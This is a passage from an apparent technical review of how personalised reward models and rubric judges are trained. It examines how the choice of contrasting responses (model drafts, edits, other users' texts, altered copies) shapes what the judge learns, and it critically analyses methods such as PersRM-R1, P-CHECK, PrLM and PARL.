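A follow-up study tested what happens when the AI text moves closer to the writer's own. Readers had found the AI paragraphs more politically extreme than the writers' own, which most writers said they did not want. Röttger and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict how extreme a paragraph would seem, and used them to select the draft whose apparent stance was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. This cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, but it also reduced how often writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph, from 58.9% to 48.8%. Writers had liked that the AI paragraphs made them seem more confident and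 clearer, and the selected drafts did this less than the unselected ones.

This result shows a problem with both kinds of training data. Writers liked the text less when it was made more faithful to their own, so resemblance to their writing is a poor proxy for their choices. But writers also kept choosing paragraphs that exaggerated their views, and warning them about the exaggeration made no reliable difference. A judge trained on those choices could learn to reward exaggeration along with clarity, whereas the writer's own paragraph at least records the stance they meant to take.

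In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people doing writing tasks where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants wrote some texts alone and, for others, edited a draft that a language model had written from their notes. The researchers measured style with a model trained to recognise authors. Editing moved the drafts towards the participant's own style, but the edited drafts were still much closer to machine text than to what the participant wrote alone. Participants nevertheless rated both kinds of text as equally representative of their style. For similar tasks in future, 58 preferred to edit a draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the draft as it was.

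Participants either missed the remaining traces of machine style, which a judge could use as a shortcut, or did not mind them. The style measure may have overstated the gap because it compared texts from different tasks. Participants also used made-up details for vows and apologies that nobody would receive. Still, their ratings of how much a text sounded like them correlated with the measured similarity at only 0.24.

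In other studies, readers who wrote neither text choose between the two, and the result depends on the reader. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 judgments of literary excerpts from 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked from prompts and examples, the trained readers favoured the human excerpts for writing quality by nearly eight to one. General readers favoured the AI excerpts by a smaller margin and hardly agreed with one another.

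Whether readers prefer human or model writing also depends on what researchers ask. According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tend to find a model's paraphrase of a scientific text clearer and more exciting than the original, but they disagree about which is more trustworthy and authentic. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) most often preferred research abstracts that a person had written and a model had edited, choosing them 45% of the time, compared with 27–28% each for purely human and purely generated ones.

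These differences affect how to interpret a judge's mistakes. *StoryAlign* (2026) tests reward models on pairs in which the human story always counts as the better one, and existing models do much worse on these than on pairs of model-written stories. The paper takes this as a sign that reward models favour machine text. That conclusion is sound if the intended readers prefer the human story in those pairs, but the split between trained and general readers suggests that they may not always do so.

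### Edits to a model's draft

A user who edits a model's draft has seen both versions and rejected one, so the pair is better evidence of preference than two texts written separately. The two versions also share most of their wording, so any machine style the user leaves in place does little to help the judge distinguish them.

The edited version may still be far from what the user wants. Someone in a hurry might cut a draft to half its length and leave its stiff tone alone. Misra and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't then imitate the edited text, but can still learn that the user prefers it to the draft. They also set out what has to be true of users for this to work. Let $e(y \to y')$ be the probability that a user given draft $y$ turns it into $y'$, and let $p^*$ be the policy that needs the least editing, subject to a penalty for moving away from the original model. The assumption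 is

$$\frac{e(y \to y')}{e(y' \to y)} = \frac{p^*(y'|x)}{p^*(y|x)}$$

If $y'$ is four times as probable as $y$ under the ideal policy, the user is four times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to do the reverse. The probability that $y'$ is the edited version in a pair of the two is then

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

where $c$ is the amount of editing the user would be expected to do and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This is the Bradley-Terry form with $-c/\beta$ as the reward. A judge trained on such pairs would learn how little the user would change in a response, which is much closer to a preference than how typical the response is of the user.

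Misra and colleagues tested the idea on summaries and emails, using a language model to simulate a user who edited drafts to satisfy hidden preferences, such as a professional greeting and closing. A thorough editor applied all the preferences each time, while a partial editor applied only some. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then measured how much the thorough editor changed the model's new drafts. The figures below are the number of word changes divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

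| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring the edited text (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models in use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

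Imitation improved summaries when the training edits were thorough but barely helped when they were partial, as the theory predicts. Preference training did better than imitation on partial edits but worse than no training on one set of summaries. The models it produced tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries but did little for emails when the training edits were partial.

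The simulated user always edits in line with its preferences, so these results can't show whether people do. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, some edits clearly reflected taste, such as changing "assistance" to "help". But participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents, and some of their changes looked like typos. A judge trained on these pairs could learn to reward factual corrections and typos as well as taste. An unedited draft is even weaker evidence of a user's preferences, since the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues left most drafts untouched, including ones that overstated their opinions.

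A judge trained on expert edits has worked beyond its training data. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,282 model-written paragraphs and professional writers' edited versions, treating the edited version as the preferred one. Their best model matched 74% of judgments on a benchmark of five datasets. Some of the benchmark's pairs contain two human texts or two model texts, so detecting machine writing doesn't help with them. In a separate test, nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time. These results are evidence that a judge can learn professional standards of quality from edits, but those standards may differ from what a given user wants.

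Researchers can also remove the difference in authorship entirely. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had annotators highlight passages they disliked in a model's response and explain why. The model then rewrote those passages one at a time, and each new version was labeled as preferred to the one before it. The same model wrote both responses in every pair, so a human's spelling or punctuation habits could not reveal which response was preferred.

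Human evaluators preferred the model trained on these revisions to one trained on ordinary choices between two responses. The models' Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses, were 1634 and 1465 respectively. Annotators took only 9% longer when they marked passages as well as choosing a response. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that a single revision may not improve a response, since a half-revised text can be inconsistent in style. The annotators were also judging answers to questions they had not asked, so there is not yet evidence that the method captures the preferences of the person asking.

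### Human replies in emotional support

In emotional-support conversations, a person in distress describes a problem and a human supporter writes the reply, so the reply's writer is not the person whose preferences matter. In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025) compared such replies with two other kinds of preferred response for preference training. One was a reply by GPT-4o, and the other was the model's own revision after generating a reflection on the user's personality, situation and emotions. The rejected response was always the model's first attempt. The team ran two rounds of DPO on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct for each kind of preferred response.

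The team scored the results by overlap with human supporters' replies to the same messages. On BLEU-2, which counts shared words and two-word phrases, the untrained model scored 11.29. Two rounds of training raised this to 16.99 with human replies as winners, 17.40 with GPT-4o's replies and 16.69 with the model's own revisions. On ROUGE-L, human replies scored highest at 15.89, against 13.73 for GPT-4o's and 12.99 for the model's revisions. Human replies had no consistent advantage, even on a test that rewards resemblance to human replies. The team favours self-revision because the model can generate fresh pairs each round with few resources, although it scored lowest of the three on both measures.

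Overlap doesn't show which replies would comfort someone, and the team did not ask people to compare the three kinds of winner. In a related test, four graduate students talked to pairs of models and chose the reply they preferred at each turn. One model had learned by imitating human supporters. The others started from that model and trained for one or two more rounds on their own revisions. The students chose replies from the models with extra training significantly more often. That training added to the human replies rather than replacing them, so the test can't show that human replies make bad examples. But it suggests that the people receiving support wanted something the first model hadn't learned from imitating human supporters.

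## How the choice of contrasting responses sets the boundary

The judge learns a density ratio, so a developer can get a different judge by replacing the negatives while keeping the same user-written responses.

Suppose 80% of the *Titanic* customer's reviews contain contractions, 60% open with the film's reputation, and the two features are independent. The table shows how much each feature raises the score with negatives from three sources.

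| Source of negatives | Share with contractions | Effect on score | Share opening with reputation | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows nothing about the customer | 20% | +1.39 | 10% | +1.79 |
| Model that imitates the customer | 70% | +0.13 | 50% | +0.18 |
| Other customers | 80% | 0 | 10% | +1.79 |

The customer writes the same way in all three rows. Contractions have no effect in the last row because other customers use them just as often. In the middle row neither feature helps much, so the judge has to find something else that separates the reviews.

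The choice of contrasting response can also affect the rubrics a model writes. *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for training language models with rubrics, gives a rubric writer a request, a stronger response and a weaker one. The writer is prompted to produce a critical rubric for each strength of the stronger response that the weaker one lacks, so a different weaker response would lead to different rubrics. It is also prompted to write rubrics for content that both responses share, which would not affect a purely contrastive loss.

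### Generic model output

The simplest negative is a response from a model that sees only the task. Generating it takes one model call for each text in the user's history. The response differs from the user's text in whatever is particular to that user, but also in the many ways that people's writing tends to differ from a machine's, such as spelling, rhythm and formatting.

The judge can therefore ignore the user. If most customers write more casually than the model, a judge that rewards casual prose will pick the right review for nearly all of them without using their past reviews. But it would pick the wrong review for a customer who writes formally. A high score on held-out pairs doesn't rule this out, because those pairs contain the same difference in style.

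### Output of a personalised generator

A personalised generator, which either has some of the user's past texts in its prompt or was trained on users' texts, makes the judge's task harder. Qiu and colleagues use five generators: one without the user's history, one with past texts in its prompt, and three trained by supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or both. Developers can also draw fresh negatives from the policy as it improves.

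If the generator already reproduces the customer's contractions and usual opening, the judge has to tell the responses apart by the differences that remain. Some of these may reflect a real preference, such as which of a film's flaws the customer chooses to mention. The rest may be traces of machine writing that personalisation did not remove.

Sun and van der Schaar argue that these traces can become a bigger problem as the negatives improve. They compare two judges trained with demonstrations as positives, one with negatives from the original model and the other with negatives from a copy fine-tuned on the demonstrations. They expect the second judge to be easier to exploit, because the fine-tuned model is already closer to the demonstrations in the qualities that matter, while the difference in origin remains. This complicates the case for near negatives, which keep the gradient large,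 because that gradient may still push the judge towards recognising machine text.

The judge can also ignore any trait that the generator copies well, even one the user cares about strongly. A judge trained only on good imitations of the *Titanic* customer would get little training in marking down a draft that lacks the customer's usual opening. Including some generic negatives, as Qiu and colleagues do, provides that training.

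Another option is to use the user's text only for grading. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, sample a pool of responses from one generator that has the user's history, and label each with its ROUGE-L overlap with what the user wrote. They train a small network, with 1 to 30 million parameters, to predict these labels from the generator's internal representations of the task, the user's history and the response. Since one model wrote every candidate, the network cannot tell good responses from bad ones by who wrote them. The paper calls the low-scoring candidates "realistic hard negatives", meaning well-formed responses that the user would not have written.

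On all nine datasets tested, this network picked better candidates than four general reward models over two hundred times its size. The team judged the candidates mainly by ROUGE-L but also checked BLEU. The network has learned to predict which draft will share the most wording with the user's text, so it has the same weaknesses as word-overlap scores.

### Altered copies of the user's text

A developer can also make a negative by changing a small part of the user's own text. The copy has almost the same topic, length and wording as the original and keeps most signs of human authorship, so the judge can distinguish the two only by what changed.

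What the judge learns depends on how the contrasting response differs from the user's. If the developer moves the complaint in a customer's review from the first paragraph to the last, the judge learns about order. If a model swaps six words for synonyms, the judge learns to prefer the customer's words to the model's, although the customer might not notice the difference. The model may also choose synonyms it tends to overuse, which would again let the judge rely on signs of machine writing, though on a smaller scale.

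*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu et al., 2025), a benchmark for personalised answers, makes this kind of change to model-written answers. One of its prompts asks for a version that is more generic or less helpful but has the same number of words, so that length does not indicate which answer is worse. A developer could apply the same prompt to a user's text.

*PersRM-R1* gives altered copies the opposite label, treating them as positives. A language model replaces five or six words in an author's paragraph with close synonyms and leaves the sentence structure and punctuation alone. This teaches the judge that a text can lose a few of the author's exact words and still be in the author's style. Either label can be reasonable, depending on whether the user would mind the change.

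### Several kinds of negative in PersRM-R1

The PersRM-R1 judge scores how well each of two responses matches the style of an exemplar, which is a text by a particular author. Its training set has about 17,200 pairs based on news articles, emails and essays by 63 authors. The positive in each pair is either an altered copy of the exemplar or another text by the same author, written for a different prompt.

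The negatives come from three sources. Some are texts by other authors. For others, a language model gets the opening sentence and the exemplar and is told to continue as the same author. The rest come from a prompt that asks for a continuation in any style, preferably surprising or even surreal, and discourages logical consistency.

To check these categories, the team had GPT-4o rate how similar each kind of response was to the exemplar, from 0 to 10. Other texts by the author averaged 9.41 and altered copies 9.39. Imitations averaged 5.89, other authors' texts 3.86 and random continuations 2.41. The team takes the gaps as a sign of good training data. The gaps also mean that GPT-4o could already tell the groups apart, since even the hardest negatives averaged about 3.5 points below the positives.

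Training has two stages. First, a 72-billion-parameter model compares both responses with the exemplar and writes a list of criteria, an analysis and a score for each response. The team discards any analysis that disagrees with the label and fine-tunes a smaller model on the rest. This filtering keeps the reasoning consistent with the labels but also removes cases where the label might be wrong.

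The second stage uses GRPO. The smaller model writes eight evaluations of each pair, and each evaluation earns a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the positive does not score higher than the negative} \\ +1 & \text{if the positive scores higher} \end{cases}$$

The reward depends only on the format and the order of the two scores. An evaluation that scores the author's text higher for a poor reason receives the same reward as one that identifies something distinctive about the author.

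The 7-billion-parameter judge was right 93.8% of the time on news articles by authors absent from training, up from 77.6% before training. Fine-tuning alone gave 86.1% and reinforcement learning alone gave 83.7%. On blogs, interviews and chat logs, which were not in the training data, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 92.3%. General scalar reward models scored between 63% and 69% across the tests. However, an untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched or slightly beat the trained judge on two of the three tests, so a large model can do most of this task without contrastive training. The test sets are also small, with five authors in the main tests and three in the test on new genres.

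The paper does not report accuracy separately for each kind of negative, which makes the 93.8% hard to interpret. If each kind made up a third of the pairs and the judge made no mistakes on two of them, its accuracy on the third would be only 81%. People wrote the positives, apart from a few replaced words, while a model wrote two of the three kinds of negative. A judge could therefore reject the imitations and random continuations just by recognising machine text. Only the texts by other authors require it to learn something about the particular author.

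One example suggests that the judge learns more than surface style. An author answered a question about gender discrimination with an essay built entirely around the experience of working as a male secretary. After reinforcement learning, the judge produced a criterion that was not in its fine-tuning data, "Argumentation Grounded in Personal Narrative", and chose the response that also based its argument on a personal story. This trait is more meaningful than punctuation, but it still describes how the author writes rather than what the author likes to read.

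### Responses by or for other users

When the negative is another person's text, both responses are human-written, so general signs of machine writing don't help the judge tell them apart. The judge has to use the user's history. It can ignore anything that users have in common, including basic quality, because a clear and accurate review by someone else still counts as a negative.

The main risk is that the judge matches topics. If one customer reviews mostly horror films and another mostly romances, the judge may be able to identify a review's author from its subject alone. Pairing two customers' reviews of the same film removes this clue, but if only one of them hated the film, the judge could rely on that difference instead. Researchers can also test a trained judge by swapping users.

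Seo and Lee (2026), in *P-CHECK*, have a language model write responses for other users instead of using those users' own texts. They start from ordinary preference pairs, so the positive is a model's response that the user chose. A language model summarises the user's past choices and writes a checklist of criteria that the chosen response meets and the rejected one fails. Some of these criteria may describe a good answer for anyone. To find the personal ones, Seo and Lee group users by their summaries and take the group farthest from the target user. From that group, they pick the three people whose preferences for this request differ most from the user's. The language model then writes a response for each of them.

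The user never rejected these extra responses, so Seo and Lee don't use them to add criteria. They use them, along with the response the user did reject, to decide how much each existing criterion should count. A language model scores every response from 1 to 10 on each criterion. Let $C$ be the chosen response's total and $N$ the average total of the negatives, and let $C_{-k}$ and $N_{-k}$ be the same totals without criterion $k$. Leaving out a very small constant that prevents division by zero, the importance of criterion $k$ is

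$$\text{importance}_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{N_{-k}}{C_{-k}} - \frac{N}{C}\right)$$

A criterion is important if removing it brings the negatives' scores closer to the chosen response's. Suppose a user asks which of two phones to buy, and the checklist has one criterion for accuracy and one for comparing the phones in bullet points. The chosen response scores 9 on both. The negatives average 9 for accuracy and 3 for bullet points, so the ratio of the totals, $N/C$, is 12/18, or 0.67. Removing the bullet-point criterion raises the ratio to 9/9, so its importance is 0.33. Removing the accuracy criterion lowers the ratio to 3/9, so its importance is zero.

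The user may care far more about accuracy than about bullet points, but every response in the comparison was accurate. Seo and Lee reduce this problem by converting the importance scores into three labels: essential, important and optional. A criterion with zero importance stays on the checklist as optional. A 3-billion-parameter model learns to write labeled checklists from a user's summary and a new request, and a separate judge scores responses against them.

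With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the checklists raised accuracy on unseen users from 52.8% to 65.1% on PRISM, the source of the training data. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 55.5% to 75.5% on a third benchmark, BESPOKE. Unlike the PersRM-R1 results, these figures measure agreement with human preference labels.

The responses written for other users explain only a small part of the improvement. When Seo and Lee left them out and calculated importance from the rejected response alone, accuracy fell by 1.7 to 3.3 points, each figure having a margin of error of about two points. Removing the importance scores entirely lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 8.8 points. The checklists also seem to have considerable room for improvement. In a preliminary test with 100 users, several judges chose correctly 81–87% of the time when they had a checklist based on the same user's other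 choices for the same request, compared with 52–57% without one.

Responses from the most distant users may differ from the user's choice in obvious ways, so a criterion can look important because it separates two broad groups of people. Such a criterion does not help the judge distinguish the user from someone with similar tastes.

### The same model without the user's profile

If a model writes both responses, one with the user's profile and one without, the judge cannot rely on differences between human and machine text. Sun and van der Schaar's preferred setup for general quality has the same advantage, because it compares a model's outputs after fine-tuning on GPT-4's demonstrations with its outputs before. Of the three ways they paired demonstrations and model outputs, this one produced the best judge for choosing among drafts. GPT-4 compared this judge's picks with those of a judge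 trained on ordinary preference data. It favoured the new judge's picks on harmlessness by 42% to 23%, with the rest tied, but favoured the other judge's picks on helpfulness by 38% to 32%.

A judge trained this way learns how the profile changes the model's output, but not necessarily whether the change is an improvement. If the model tends to mention a customer's favourite director in every review, the judge will reward these mentions even if the customer finds them irritating.

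*PrLM* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 5,000 triplets, each with a request, a response written with some of the user's past texts in the prompt, and a response written without them. The reward model is BERT, a small language model that reads text but does not generate it. Its input is only the request and one response, without the user's past texts, so it cannot check whether the response suits this user.

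Let $g(y|x,H)$ be the probability that the generator writes response $y$ to request $x$ when it has profile $H$, and $g(y|x)$ the probability without a profile. By the same derivation as before, the best possible score is

$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\mathbb{E}_H\big[g(y|x,H)\big]}{g(y|x)} + c(x)$$

The average is taken over the profiles of everyone who might make the request. If two customers ask for a five-star review of *Titanic* in the same words, a draft tailored to the first gets the same score for both. The score measures how much a response looks like it came from some profile.

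The profile also shows the generator what kind of text to write. On news headlines, the untrained model had a ROUGE-1 score of 1.29 without past headlines and 9.66 with them. A score near 1 suggests that it often failed to write anything like a headline. If so, the reward model could separate many pairs by format alone. The gap was smaller for titles of scholarly papers, where the model scored 25.2 without a profile and 30.2 with one.

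Zhang and colleagues then trained a generator with a reward based mostly on word overlap with the user's real text, plus a small contribution from the reward model. Adding the reward model raised ROUGE-L from 9.4 to 10.4 on headlines, from 29.4 to 30.9 on paper titles and from 28.6 to 30.1 on tweets. The reward model therefore helped, but the gains could come from better formatting as well as better personalisation.

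PersonaFeedback shows more clearly what a judge learns from these pairs. Tao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer questions with and without a description of an invented user, and labelled the answer written with the description as preferred. They added 10,000 of these pairs to 3,632 training pairs about general helpfulness. Their test set has three levels of difficulty, and nine annotators chose the better answer for the described user. The easy pairs are much like the training pairs, comparing a personalised answer with a generic or mismatched one. In the hard pairs, both answers are personalised, and the annotators agreed only moderately on which was better.

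On questions specific to the user, adding the persona pairs raised a 3-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 59.6% to 88.7% on easy pairs, but only from 62.7% to 64.8% on hard pairs. A half-billion-parameter judge went from 33.6% to 85.9% on easy pairs and from 54.7% to 57.1% on hard ones. Hard pairs leave less room for improvement, since the best model in the benchmark reached only 71.3% on them, but both judges still improved mostly on the contrast they had trained on.

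The judges may also have learned to reward detail. Tao and colleagues used an existing reward model to rate how verbose each answer was. The more verbose answer was the correct choice in 84% of the easy pairs, close to the trained judges' accuracy, but in only 61% of the hard ones. A personalised answer usually contains more specifics than a generic one, so a judge can do well on easy pairs without checking whether the specifics fit the user.

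The table lists what each kind of negative lets the judge ignore, and what the judge may confuse as a result.

| Negative | What the judge can ignore | Confusion left open |
|---|---|---|
| Generic model output | The user's history | This user's writing and human writing in general |
| Output of a personalised generator | Traits the generator copies well | Subtle preferences and leftover machine style |
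| Slightly altered copy of the user's text | Everything the two versions share | Changes the user would mind and changes the user would not notice |
| Response by or for another user | Quality and tastes that users share | The user's preferences and the user's usual topics or broad group |
| Same model without the user's profile | Whether the profile improved the response | A response that suits this user and one that is merely detailed, well formatted or tailored to someone else |

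## PARL: learning a user's rubrics by contrast with model output

Qiu and colleagues published PARL (Preference-Aware Rubric Learning), a rubric system, in May 2026. They tested its rubric checklists on text from 14 generators, only some of which had learned from people's writing, so the results give some idea of what the rubrics detect.

### From past texts to a checklist

The rubric writer is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. It receives up to ten of the user's latest texts and a prompt asking for ten rubrics. Each rubric should describe one feature, allow a clear yes-or-no answer, hold for every text in the history and set this user apart from others. It should also apply to anything the user might write about next, so a rubric for the *Titanic* customer can't mention shipwrecks.

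An evaluator model then checks each rubric against the same past texts, and PARL drops the rubrics that too few texts satisfy. The paper's example threshold is 100%, which removes many real tendencies. If the customer opens 80% of reviews with the film's reputation, the chance that all ten past reviews open that way is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, assuming the reviews are independent. A habit that appears in 99% of the customer's reviews would pass about 90% of the time.

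The filter therefore favours things the customer always does, which are often habits of wording and structure. A preference that matters only for some films, such as a dislike of long battle scenes, would not show in every review. The filter also can't remove rubrics that nearly any review satisfies, such as "gives an opinion of the film", which only the training discourages.

### The margin product and the two rewards

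For each user in training, the team hides one of the user's texts from the rubric writer. The team's five generators, from the unpersonalised model to the fine-tuned ones, respond to the same task, and their responses are the negatives. The evaluator estimates the probability that each of the six texts satisfies each rubric. A text's score $S$ is the average of these probabilities.

The central quantity is the margin product:

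$$\Gamma = \prod_{i=1}^{5} \sigma\big(\kappa\,(S_{\text{user}} - S_i)\big)$$

Each factor is the Bradley-Terry probability that the user's text beats one negative. If the comparisons are independent, the product of the factors is the probability that it beats all five. The scaling factor $\kappa$ is 20. Without it, even a user score of 1 against five negatives at 0 would give a product of only 0.21.

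Suppose the user's text scores 0.9 and there are just two negatives, at 0.5 and 0.8. The margins are 0.4 and 0.1, and the product depends heavily on the scaling:

| Scaling | Factor for the negative at 0.5 | Factor for the negative at 0.8 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | σ(8) = 0.9997 | σ(2) = 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 5 | σ(2) = 0.881 | σ(0.5) = 0.622 | 0.548 |

At a scaling of 20, the product falls short of 1 almost entirely because of the closer negative. Rubrics that lowered that negative's score from 0.8 to 0.7 would raise the product from 0.88 to 0.98, while lowering the other negative's score from 0.5 to 0.4 would add only 0.0003. At a scaling of 5, the same changes would add 0.10 and 0.03. The higher scaling therefore makes the reward depend more on the negatives that are hardest to separate from the user's text.

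With high scaling, one effective rubric can also be enough. If every text satisfies three of a checklist's four rubrics and only the user's text satisfies the fourth, the margin over each negative is 0.25 and the product over five negatives is 0.97. The first three rubrics would then carry no information about the user, and the fourth could be a shortcut.

PARL comes in two versions with different rewards:

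$$R_A = \lambda\, C\, S_{\text{user}}\, \Gamma \qquad\qquad R_B = \lambda\, C\, \Gamma$$

The factor $C$ is $\min(1, m/2)$, where $m$ is the number of rubrics that survive the filter. The reward is therefore zero with no surviving rubrics, halved with one, and full with two or more. The constant $\lambda$ is 10, but its value makes no practical difference because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. With at least two surviving rubrics, the reward in the worked example at a scaling of 20 is 7.9 under PARL-A and 8.8 under PARL-B.

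The versions differ in whether the checklist has to describe the user's text well. Suppose one checklist scores the user's text 0.9 and all five negatives 0.5, while another scores the user's text 0.4 and the negatives 0. The margins are equal, so PARL-B gives both checklists a reward of 9.98. PARL-A gives the first 8.98 and the second 3.99.

The rubric writer produces five competing checklists for each user, which form one GRPO group. Its input doesn't include the negatives, so it learns from the rewards which kinds of rubric tend to separate users' texts from model output, and applies this to the next user's history. A rubric that works for most users, such as one about run-on sentences, can therefore earn a reward repeatedly.

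### Results on reviews, posts and headlines

Qiu and colleagues used Amazon reviews of films, television and books by 2,242 customers, Reddit posts by 2,452 people, and news headlines by 827 authors. For Reddit, the generators had to write a post from its author's summary. They tested on each user's most recent text, and all the generators were versions of Qwen3-8B.

The evaluator in these tests was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family. A text satisfied a rubric if the evaluator gave "yes" a probability above 0.5, and passed only if it satisfied every rubric on the user's checklist. PARL-A checklists averaged four rubrics on Amazon and about five on the other datasets.

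The table shows how often each kind of text passed under PARL-A. The generator trained with GRPO alone was rewarded for word overlap with users' real texts.

| Source of the text | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Model without the user's history | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |
| Model with past texts in its prompt | 32.5% | 26.7% | 46.8% |
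| The same, reasoning before it writes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 41.5% |
| Model trained with GRPO | 83.2% | 26.8% | 49.6% |
| Model trained by supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Model trained with both | 90.5% | 77.0% | 77.5% |

Users' texts passed most often on all three datasets. Their pass rate was higher than the strongest generator's by 2.6 percentage points on Amazon (about 58 reviews in the test set), 7.8 on Reddit (about 190 posts) and 1.8 on headlines (about 15 headlines).

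PARL-B's leads were 0.3, 3.6 and 5.4 points, so neither version was consistently better. PARL-B was much more lenient on Amazon, where 56.7% of unpersonalised reviews passed. The paper marks all six leads as statistically significant, even the one of 0.3 points, which is only a handful of reviews. A difference that small could hardly be significant across more than 2,200 users. The tests may instead have compared the five repeated runs of each evaluation, whose results barely vary.

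The all-or-nothing measure also makes some differences look larger than they are. On Amazon, unpersonalised reviews satisfied 56.5% of individual rubrics, but only 27.2% passed the whole checklist. Users' reviews satisfied 97.7% of individual rubrics, and the strongest generator's reviews satisfied 96.9%.

Training made the rubrics more usable. When the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote them, about half of the Amazon customers had no rubric that passed the filter, and the average was 0.7 per customer. After training, 99.3% of customers had at least one, compared with 84.6% for the untrained 235-billion-parameter model. The strongest generator's headlines scored 1.2 points higher than users' own under the untrained Qwen3-8B's rubrics and 2.2 points higher under the larger model's.

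The improvement in separating texts depends on the margin product. PARL-0, another version that the team trained solely to write rubrics the user's text satisfies, learned to write about ten rubrics per user that almost everything satisfies. On Amazon and headlines, at least 99.6% of every kind of text passed. On Reddit, 97.2% of unpersonalised posts passed, compared with 95.4% of users' own, although only half the posts passed when a model without the user's history reasoned before writing them.

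Qiu and colleagues also gave the large evaluator the user's past texts and asked it directly for a score from 1 to 5. It did reasonably well on Amazon, but on Reddit it scored some generic output above users' own posts, and its scores for headlines followed no clear pattern. The team treats this as a weakness of direct scoring, although the evaluator may have rated some generic posts as better responses.

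### Ablations, history length and transfer

The team then tested PARL-A on the Amazon task with parts removed or changed. A negative lead means the strongest generator passed more often than the users did.

| Version | Users' texts that passed | Lead in points | Users with at least one rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, ten past reviews | 93.1% | 2.6 | 99.3% |
| Eight past reviews | 92.1% | 1.9 | 99.1% |
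| Five past reviews | 91.8% | 0.2 | 96.7% |
| Two past reviews | 93.0% | −0.7 | 91.3% |
| No past reviews | 95.3% | −1.8 | 81.1% |
| No consistency filter | 91.6% | 1.1 | 90.5% |
| No reinforcement learning | 93.1% | 0.1 | 49.1% |
| Higher reward for more rubrics | 93.5% | −0.7 | 100.0% |

The lead grew steadily with the number of past reviews and had not levelled off at ten. PARL is therefore of little use for new users, a limitation noted in the paper. PARL also treats a user's preferences as fixed, so old reviews count as much as recent ones.

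Removing the consistency filter more than halved the lead. It also left fewer users with a usable rubric, which is odd because a filter can only remove rubrics. The team may have removed the filter from training but kept it in the test.

The last row replaces the factor $C$ with $m/10$, so every extra rubric up to ten increases the reward. The average checklist grew from 4.0 to 6.6 rubrics, but the fine-tuned generator's reviews now passed more often than the users' own. Many of the additional rubrics were presumably too general to help, as with PARL-0.

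To test transfer, Qiu and colleagues trained the rubric writer on film and book reviews, then gave it music reviews by customers it had not seen. Users' own reviews still passed often under PARL-A and PARL-B, and the rubrics still separated them from model output. PARL-0 again passed almost everything. The team concludes that the rubric writer had learned to identify lasting features of a person's style and had not just memorised patterns in one dataset. But the music reviews also came from Amazon and the negatives still came from Qwen3-8B, so a rubric writer that had learned how Amazon customers differ from Qwen3-8B would transfer just as well.

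The same applies to generators that supplied no negatives in training. On Amazon, PARL-A passed 25.7% of reviews from PAG, which adds a summary of the user's history to the prompt, and 35.4% from R2P, which guides the model's reasoning with a template. It passed 86.7% from NextQuill, which uses supervised fine-tuning that focuses on the words most affected by the user's preferences, and 86.6% from TagPR, which combines fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to improve reasoning about the user. The rubrics thus work on new personalisation methods, but they have not been tested on a different model family, whose writing might differ from Qwen's.

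### Personal style or machine style

Qiu and colleagues take these results as a success. They reason that fine-tuned generators often pass because they imitate users well and are hard to tell from users, so rubrics that still rank the user's text higher must capture fine personal detail. But the rubrics could also be detecting machine style. Prompted models would then fail because they write like models, and fine-tuned generators would pass because they have learned from human text to write less like one.

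The table shows the lead of users' texts over each generator's, in percentage points, before and after training. The change is one indication of what PARL-A learned. The "before" figures use rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B.

| Generator | Amazon, before | Amazon, after | Reddit, before | Reddit, after | Headlines, before | Headlines, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 38 | 66 | 47 | 63 | 15 | 50 |
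| Past texts in the prompt | 31 | 61 | 28 | 58 | 6 | 36 |
| GRPO | 0 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 2 | 34 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 | −1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | −1 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

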